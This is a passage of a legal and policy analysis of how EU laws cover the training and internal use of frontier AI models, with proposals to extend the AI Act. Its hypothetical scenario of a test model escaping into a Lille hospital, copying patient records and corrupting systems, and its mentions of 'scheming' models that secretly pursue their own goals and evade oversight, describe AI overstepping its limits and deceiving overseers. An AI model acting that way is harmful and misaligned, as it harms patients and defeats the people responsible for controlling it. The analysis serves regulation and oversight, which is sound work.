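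- The directive excludes free open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds that software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in it and the volunteer is not.

Publishing weights for free does not always qualify for the open-source exclusion, because free supply can be commercial, as when a company gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service. The recitals also exclude the mere content of digital files, so the publisher might argue that weights are information rather than software, but that defence would be weak for a finished model that people download to run.

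The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with the cases that product liability leaves out. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's negligence had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by an unreleased model must therefore rely on national liability law, which differs between countries and may require them to prove how a mistake in a test environment led an agent to their server.

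### Hosting, exports and trade secrets

The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including model repositories, to provide a way to report illegal content and to deal with reports promptly and carefully. A repository that knows content is illegal and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. But content is illegal only if it breaches some other law. Stolen weights probably qualify, as does a model built and sold for hacking. A repository can leave a lawfully published model online even if its abilities are alarming, because the model is not illegal content. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks they create, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

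The Dual-Use Regulation controls exports from the EU of items with both civilian and military uses. The Commission's 2025 version of the control list has no entry for AI model weights as such. It covers some software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software", which might include a model trained specifically for hacking but not a general-purpose one. Sending a controlled file out of the EU electronically counts as an export, so a Paris laboratory could need a licence to share a hacking model with its New York office.

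The regulation does not control software or technology that is "in the public domain", meaning available for anyone to pass on without restriction. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a hacking model to one customer in Brazil, but not to share it once the weights are public. Authorities could argue that the first upload still needs a licence, since the file is not yet public when the developer sends it. National law sets the penalties.

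Trade-secret law lets the developer itself sue when someone steals its weights. The 2016 directive protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Courts can order people to stop using the weights, destroy their copies and pay damages. They can do the same to a business that bought a copy in good faith, once it knows or should know that someone took the weights unlawfully. After a widespread leak, though, the weights may no longer be secret, and the claim may survive only against the thief and those who knew of the theft early on.

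No public authority enforces trade-secret law, so a developer that prefers to avoid publicity can choose not to act. If an escaped agent copies a company's confidential source code, that company may use the same law to sue the agent's developer. Under the directive, acquiring a trade secret through unauthorised access can be unlawful even if it was unintentional.

### The laws compared

"Developer" in the table means the company that trained the model. The sanctions are the highest that normally apply.

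| Law | What triggers it, and for whom | Sanction | Training | Internal use | Test escape | Published weights | Leaked weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Processing personal data, for organisations within its territorial limits | €20 million or 4% of turnover; deletion | Yes | Yes | Always for an EU victim that holds personal data, less often for the developer | If they contain personal data | If they contain personal data |
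| NIS2 | Running networks in a listed sector, for medium and large organisations | €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more if national law allows | Network security only | Network security only | Mainly the victim | No | If the thief broke into a covered organisation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Supplying connected products in the EU, for manufacturers | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | No | No | Only flaws in products on sale | Perhaps, if commercial | Perhaps, if a product on sale is affected |
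| Directive 2013/40 | Attacking a system intentionally, for anyone | Prison; fines for companies | No | No | Only with human intent | Only hacking tools | The thief |
| Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product, for manufacturers | Compensation | No | If in use in the EU | Only if the model is on the market or in service | If commercial | Unlikely |
| Digital Services Act | Hosting other people's content, for online services | 6% of turnover | No | No | No | If illegal | Yes, after a report |
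| Dual-Use Regulation | Exporting listed items from the EU, for exporters | Set by each country | No | Transfers abroad | No | Not once public | Unclear |
| Trade-secret law | Taking or using secrets unlawfully, for anyone | Court orders; damages | No | No | If the model copies secrets | No | While still secret |

Of these laws, only the GDPR applies directly to training, and it applies because of the personal data used. If a model escapes its test environment, whether most of the useful laws apply depends on a person's intent or on where the developer does business.

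### A test model breaks into a French hospital

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco is testing a new model. It has no office, staff or customers in Europe, so the AI Act probably does not cover the model. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the model gets out of its test environment and into the servers of a public hospital in Lille. It copies 30,000 patient records and corrupts the admissions database, and the hospital has to send ambulances elsewhere for a day. The hospital discovers the break-in at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the laboratory learns of it on Thursday.

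| Who could act | Against whom, and on what ground | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency | The hospital, under NIS2 if French law applies it to the hospital | Early warning due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, fuller report by 9 a.m. on Friday |
| CNIL | The hospital, under the GDPR's rules on security and data breaches | Notice due by 9 a.m. on Friday |
| Paris prosecutors, who have nationwide powers over cybercrime | The laboratory or its staff, for a computer crime | Can open an investigation on Tuesday; getting evidence from California may take months |
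| CNIL | The laboratory, for processing patients' data | Doubtful that it can act at all |
| A French civil court | The laboratory, for damages under national law | Urgent orders within days or weeks; damages probably after years |

All the reporting deadlines apply to the hospital. None of these EU laws requires the laboratory to tell anyone in France what happened, although the laboratory may be the only party that can explain how the model got in and where the records are now.

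The prosecutors have clear jurisdiction because the European Parliament and Council required each member state to establish jurisdiction over attacks on systems in its territory, wherever the offender is. A member state's contact point must say within eight hours whether it will answer an urgent request from another member state. That arrangement does not cover California, so the prosecutors would depend on other agreements with the United States.

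These offences are difficult to apply here because they require intent. There was probably no offence under the directive if the laboratory believed that its test environment was closed and stopped the model on Thursday. But there may well have been an offence if an engineer saw the hospital's name in the logs on Monday afternoon and waited to see what the model would do. In that case, the corrupted database would matter more than the copied records, because damaging data on critical infrastructure carries the higher penalty.

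If someone died, the French offence of negligent homicide could also apply, but it would be hard to prove what caused the death. After a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020, an ambulance had to take a woman to another hospital, and she died. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated but could not show that the delay had killed her.

The GDPR probably does not apply to the laboratory, even though it now holds 30,000 French patients' records, so CNIL has a weak case. The laboratory was not offering the patients anything or monitoring their behaviour, and it has no EU office whose activities the test could relate to. If it had a Dublin subsidiary that sold an older model, CNIL could argue that the test was part of the same business, but the Irish authority would normally lead the case. CNIL could still take urgent measures in France for up to three months. Under the Court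 of Rome's reasoning, a laboratory that opened its Dublin office after the break-in might escape both authorities.

The Product Liability Directive would not help either. The hospital is not an individual, and the laboratory neither sold the model in the Union nor put it into service there. The hospital would have to sue under French liability law, which normally applies because the damage happened in France. It might argue that the laboratory was negligent, or that the laboratory is strictly liable for a thing in its custody, although whether that rule covers software is debatable. If the hospital won, it would still have to get an American court to enforce the judgment.

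Suppose instead that the model had got in through a flaw in the hospital's commercial firewall. The manufacturer might then have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning about it. The Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and a model following test instructions may not count as malicious. The manufacturer should report the flaw anyway, because other attackers could use it.

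### Assessing dangerous capabilities before harm occurs

Several of these laws require assessments in advance, but not of a model's dangerous capabilities. The GDPR requires organisations to assess data processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, which could include large-scale training on personal data. An assessor would check whether the model might reveal someone's medical history, but would have no reason to test whether it could break into a hospital's computer systems. NIS2 assessments cover the organisation's own networks and the services that depend on them. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess how attackers could exploit their products. The largest online platforms must assess the risks of their services.

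A laboratory could therefore comply with all eight laws while knowing very little about its model. For example, a company in Grenoble might train a model on licensed code and synthetic mathematics, without personal data, keep the weights on a well-protected cluster, and sell nothing. If it never checked whether the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software, it would break none of these laws, and no authority could use them to demand such a check.

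Liability gives the company some reason to test. If the model caused harm, a court would judge whether the company had been negligent by asking what a careful developer would have done, and could look at the safety tests that other laboratories run. But it would do so only after the harm, and only if someone sued. A small company may also be unable to pay compensation for a large accident, so the threat of liability influences it less than the size of the risk would suggest.

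Lagodinsky, the member of the European Parliament, told MLex in September 2026 that a model's risk arises with its "technological availability" rather than its public release. California's SB 53 is already closer to that view because, as Pistillo notes, it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The San Francisco laboratory in the hospital case might therefore have had to consider such risks under Californian law, even though no EU law required it to.

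## Proposals to extend the Act to training and internal use

A laboratory that keeps its models off the EU market may be able to comply with EU law without testing whether they are dangerous. The EU could change this with new guidance, a revised Code of Practice, an amendment to the Act, or a notification or licensing scheme for large training runs. In late September 2026 the Commission had not decided whether to tighten its AI rules. According to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, it was weighing the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting if other countries did not follow.

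### Clearer guidance from the Commission

Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption for testing. He told MLex that the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models, but that it "would need to be updated" if the exemption also covered a model that broke out of its test environment and entered the market on its own.

The Future of Life Institute's objection to a "regulatory black hole" is also about how to read the Act rather than how to change it. If Andrš is right that the Act may already cover models used only in-house, guidance might be enough in many cases.

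The Commission can revise its guidelines without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The 2025 version took about three months from public consultation to publication. A useful revision would answer three questions:

- Can a model with systemic risk ever benefit from the exemption for purely internal processes? The Commission's guidelines and its earlier questions and answers differ on this.
- Which duties apply during training, and when do they end if the developer gives up on a release?
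- Does Article 2(8) still protect a test if the model can reach outside systems?

However, guidance cannot add words to the Act. The rules for models would still lack the phrase "putting into service", and a company could still ask the Court of Justice to reject the Commission's reading. The main legal benefit would be to make it harder for companies facing a fine to plead uncertainty. Guidance would have little effect on a US laboratory that uses its new model only in America.

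### A revised Code of Practice

Signatories of the Code file their detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. A revised Code could require the reports earlier, when a company's own staff first use a model widely. Article 56 tasks the AI Office with facilitating reviews of the Code. The original took a little over nine months to draft.

Much of the content of an extension could come from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early attempt by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues to design rules for internal deployment. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They cover only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. They mainly worry that a company could unknowingly use a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues its own goals, for AI research. They also fear that a company could gather great economic and political power before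 outsiders notice how capable its models have become.

They make five recommendations, all addressed to companies:

1. Extend safety policies to internal use, and test a system for scheming before staff start using it.
2. Decide who may use the system and for what, with several levels of access.
3. Set up a team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it.
4. Give selected staff and government agencies a document describing the system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before internal use begins.
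5. Prepare emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail.

The fourth recommendation would help the AI Office most, because the Office may not currently know that an internal model exists. The idea has precedents in the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. Stix and colleagues reviewed these rules and found that they often combine risk assessment, limits on internal access, and disclosure of safety-critical information to selected recipients. They also suggest that governments could offer companies energy or help with security in return for information.

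An incentive of this kind would probably be necessary, because the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and a signatory that disliked the new commitments could leave. The Commission also could not fine a signatory for breaking a promise about a model that the Act does not cover. Revising the Code would work best for companies that already sell in Europe and want good relations with the AI Office.

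### Amending Article 2(8) or the market trigger

Deleting or narrowing Article 2(8) would mean that the Act no longer excluded testing before release, but the duties for models would still fall only on companies that place models on the market. To cover internal use, legislators would also have to change that condition, for instance by adding "or putting into service" to the rules for models. The Act would then clearly cover the Dublin engineers' use of an unreleased model, but not use by a laboratory with no European staff, because putting into service means first use in the Union.

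Parliament proposed something close to this in June 2023. Article 28b of its negotiating position would have applied to "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Before making such a model available on the market "or putting it into service", a provider would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and register the model in an EU database. Parliament also wanted to let the Commission specify the research exemption through secondary legislation, to prevent companies from abusing it.

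In October 2023, Spain, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, suggested several tiers of rules, with outside red-teaming for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The December compromise kept binding duties and created the class of models with systemic risk. It left out Parliament's "putting into service" wording for models and the Commission's power to specify the research exemption.

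This history weakens Pistillo's suggestion that legislators may have seen no need to mention models in the rules on putting into service, because they had a text in front of them that did mention models there. Still, the negotiators rewrote the whole chapter on models, so the change does not prove that they meant to exempt internal use.

Only the Commission can propose an amendment, although Parliament can ask it to. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the text. The Commission could not extend the Act through secondary legislation, because such legislation may not alter the essential elements of a law.

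The Digital Omnibus shows how fast an amendment can pass when most of the institutions want it. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, as Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. Parliament approved it in June. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the changes took effect in July, about eight months after the proposal. The original Act took more than three years. An extension to internal use would probably take longer than the Omnibus but less time than the original Act. Companies would then need time to prepare, so new duties before 2028 seem unlikely.

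### What the Omnibus left alone

The Omnibus did not extend the Act to training or internal use. It left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and the market trigger for models unchanged. Most of the changes concerned AI systems. Besides the delay to the high-risk rules, the law firm WSGR lists the transfer of AI in machinery to separate machinery rules. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* also lists simpler duties for smaller organisations and new restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the package as simplification that preserves the Act's main provisions.

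Some critics say the changes did not simplify the Act enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems. That complaint has little to do with frontier laboratories, but reopening the Act to cover internal use would also give its critics a chance to weaken other parts.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes the same division in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet". She argued that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones, and that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules. Lagodinsky replied that escaped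 agents and improving hacking skills were reasons to strengthen safeguards. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, and Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, objected to letting large companies write their own rules.

The member states' governments would be hard to persuade too. When Members of Parliament also asked the Commission to revive the AI Liability Directive, Commissioner Jozef Síkela answered that the Commission had supported it but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents them. Some of these governments had already opposed binding rules for models in 2023.

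Industry views differ. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. In September 2026, some technology executives were arguing that slowing down could give China an advantage, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). But Faegre Drinker reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive has called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI.

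The Commission has so far defended the existing law. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in August that the Act provides safeguards against hostile actors seeking to exploit AI (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*). In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced talks with the leading US laboratories about the risks of more advanced models, though these talks place no duties on the laboratories.

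### Notifying or licensing large training runs

A bigger change would be to regulate the training run. The milder version would require anyone planning a run above a set amount of compute to notify the authorities, whether or not they intended to sell the model in Europe. Most of the Commission's descriptions of the Act's current duty to notify make it depend on that intention. Legislators could remove that condition by amending one article, which makes this the easiest way to let the AI Office know which models exist.

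In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials could send demands only to developers they know about, and that the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years without officials finding out.

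Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need permission before it started. EU law already has a similar requirement for work with genetically modified microbes. A 2009 directive on their contained use requires laboratories to notify the authorities before first using premises for this work, and to get prior consent for the more dangerous classes, even if they never sell anything. An authority can take up to 90 days to decide on work in those classes in new premises. A delay that long could exceed the training run itself, which took 72 days in the earlier example.

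The dangers of a model that does not exist yet are harder to predict than those of a microbe, so a review before training might not give officials enough useful information to justify the delay. They would have only a compute estimate, a description of the data and a safety plan. They could check whether the laboratory was secure and had agreed to pause for testing at certain points, but not whether the finished model would be good at hacking. A licence that authorised the facility and set conditions for testing would therefore make more sense than one that tried to judge each model in advance.

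Axel Voss, a German conservative, comes closest to this among the members of Parliament who spoke in October. Soares reports that he proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with incident notification, liability rules and mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. That testing would not cover models that never enter the market, so oversight of them would depend largely on whether inspectors could visit laboratories. Parliament's constitutional affairs committee has backed an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation, and Lagodinsky has called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China.

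A treaty could cover laboratories that EU law cannot, but it would depend on other governments. According to Uuk, Finland and Norway are leading an effort to create a global monitor for AI safety. The EU supports it and another 20 countries have signed up, but the US government opposes international regulation. An EU licensing law would not need US consent, but it would probably take several years, and most of the largest training runs would happen outside the EU.

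### Laws in California and New York that name internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, address internal use directly. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which SB 53 defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These duties apply to the company even for a model it never sells, whereas duties under the EU Act depend on what has happened to each model.

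The two laws are nearly identical on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. In SB 53, catastrophic risk means the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

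The laws differ in how officials learn about developers and incidents:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
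| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on critical safety risks, and an anonymous reporting channel | No provision |
| Territorial limit | California law | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

Neither law defines "extensively". A company whose 200 researchers use a new model every day would surely meet the test, but one that gives the model to a team of five for a month might not. Both laws also let the company decide when changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures.

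Under both laws, the states receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. New York officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. SB 53 partly makes up for the lack of verification by protecting whistleblowers, because an employee may know that a summary is misleading.

European officials would not automatically see what developers report to California, since the state's law provides for sharing reports with state bodies and the federal government. The AI Office could ask a company that also sells in the EU for a copy of what it sent to California, which the company could provide with almost no extra work.

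### Whether Article 114 supports rules on models nobody sells

The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. A developer could argue that Article 114 gives the EU no power to regulate a model that never reaches any market.

The leading case is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), in which the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising. The Court held that differences between national laws and an abstract risk of obstacles to trade are not enough to justify EU internal market legislation. Banning advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols, for example, did nothing to help trade. A duty to assess models that stay inside a laboratory could face the same objection, especially if no member state had or was planning a law on the subject.

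But the EU has used Article 114 to regulate research before. Its 2010 directive on animal experiments, which is based on that article, requires authorities to approve each research project, including those that never lead to a product. Legislators justified it partly on the ground that different national rules could obstruct trade in products developed using such experiments. The Court also held in *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003) that a measure under this article need not have an actual link with free movement in every situation it covers.

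The same reasoning applies to a company that uses an unreleased model to build one it will sell. If France required strict controls on such work and Ireland required none, companies in the two countries would compete for the same customers on unequal terms. Legislators would need evidence that national laws were diverging or were likely to diverge, and should tie the new duties to companies active on the market. Such a law would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

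A laboratory that sells nothing and builds nothing for sale is much harder to cover. The EU could use Article 352 of the treaty, which allows action needed for the EU's objectives when no other article gives the power, but all the member states would have to agree. The environmental powers behind the directive on modified microbes would not suit software well. National laws are probably the safer route for such laboratories.

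### Foreign laboratories, research and verification

Von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to benefit from it. If most frontier models continue to come from America and China, the EU will influence their developers mainly by setting conditions on access to its market. It could require a company that sells any general-purpose model in the EU to assess all its most capable models, wherever it uses them. The EU already regulates foreign companies in this way. Its corporate due diligence directive, for example, applies to non-EU companies with high turnover in the EU and covers harm in other parts of the world.

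American AI companies could object that the EU should not regulate what their engineers do in California. A duty to assess the risks of training and internal use would be easier to defend if it covered only risks that could reach Europe, such as a model escaping onto the internet. Companies could also leave the EU market, but few would give up all their European customers to avoid writing a risk assessment. They might be more willing to leave if the EU demanded the weights of an unreleased model.

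Extending the Act could also burden academics. Wernick and Meding warn that researchers who publish their models may already face the same rules as Meta or Google, without the time, money and expertise to comply. Their concern applies most to changes that simply narrow the research exclusions, because those would affect doctoral students as well as OpenAI. A high compute threshold avoids most of this problem. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but for now it separates university departments from frontier laboratories fairly well.

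The most practical objection concerns verification. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. As Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to use its existing powers fully, including fines and the removal of models from the market. According to the New York Times report, the AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people in the autumn.

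It is easier to check that a large computing cluster exists than to check what it is used for. A cluster of 16,000 H100 chips draws roughly 20 megawatts, so a laboratory cannot easily hide it from its electricity supplier. But electricity use does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Cloud providers' invoices and the developer's own logs would help, if officials had the right to see them.

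Internal use is harder to verify. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing drugs on people. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model through an API, source code or other technical means, but its articles on models do not provide for resident inspectors. Without more staff and better access, a wider law would mostly produce more documents that nobody could check. That is a good reason to build inspection capacity first, but a weak reason to exclude internal models, because officials can learn from even an unverified report that a model exists, and can hold the company to what it reported.

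### One draft amendment applied to three cases

Lagodinsky's statement did not include wording. A draft that borrowed California's focus on the developer and stayed close to Article 114 might read:

> An organisation that supplies a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, or is established in the Union, shall comply with Article 55 for every model with systemic risk that it uses for any purpose other than testing that model. Article 2(8) shall not exclude such use.

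Suppose a group of European universities trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The compute is about 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold and the draft does not affect it. With 200 billion parameters, the total rises to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is presumed to have systemic risk. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and could complete the larger run in less than three weeks at 50% utilisation.

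If the universities built the larger model solely for science, Article 2(6) would still exempt it. If they also meant it for hospitals and town halls, the draft would apply once staff used the model for ordinary work, perhaps months before publication. The universities would then need a full risk assessment for a model that might be much less capable than those already available to download, which seems the wrong result. Legislators could exempt internal models that are less capable than published ones, as the Code already does for its security commitments.

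If a San Francisco company that sells an older model in Spain trains a new one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the draft does not apply to the new model while the company is only training and testing it. That is a serious omission, because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was being tested at the time. The draft would not have covered that prototype if OpenAI had used it only for testing.

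Removing the exception for testing would apply all of Article 55 to every large training run, which is more than this problem requires. A narrower rule would require developers to contain and monitor any test in which a model tries to attack computer systems, and to report escapes, whether or not anyone uses the model for other work. It should also apply below the compute threshold, since a smaller model that specialises in hacking could escape too. Neither change would cover a company that has no establishment in the EU and supplies no model there.

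Once the company's engineers use the new model as an internal research agent to write code for its successor, the draft would apply, even if all the engineers work in California. The company could no longer avoid the duties by moving the work out of Dublin, and a developer in Paris would face the same rules as its American rivals.

The draft would also apply if the company used the model only to summarise meetings. This is a heavier burden than the risk justifies, but the company could avoid it by using an older model it had already assessed.

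Distillation is a bigger problem. The company could leave the large model in storage and give its engineers a smaller one, distilled from it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the parent model's compute does not count, the smaller model would stay below the threshold even if it did research almost as well. The Commission could designate it only if it knew the model existed. Legislators could close this gap by counting the parent's compute for models in internal use. That would also cover many small, harmless tools distilled from large models, so the rule should apply only to models that can write and run code without supervision.
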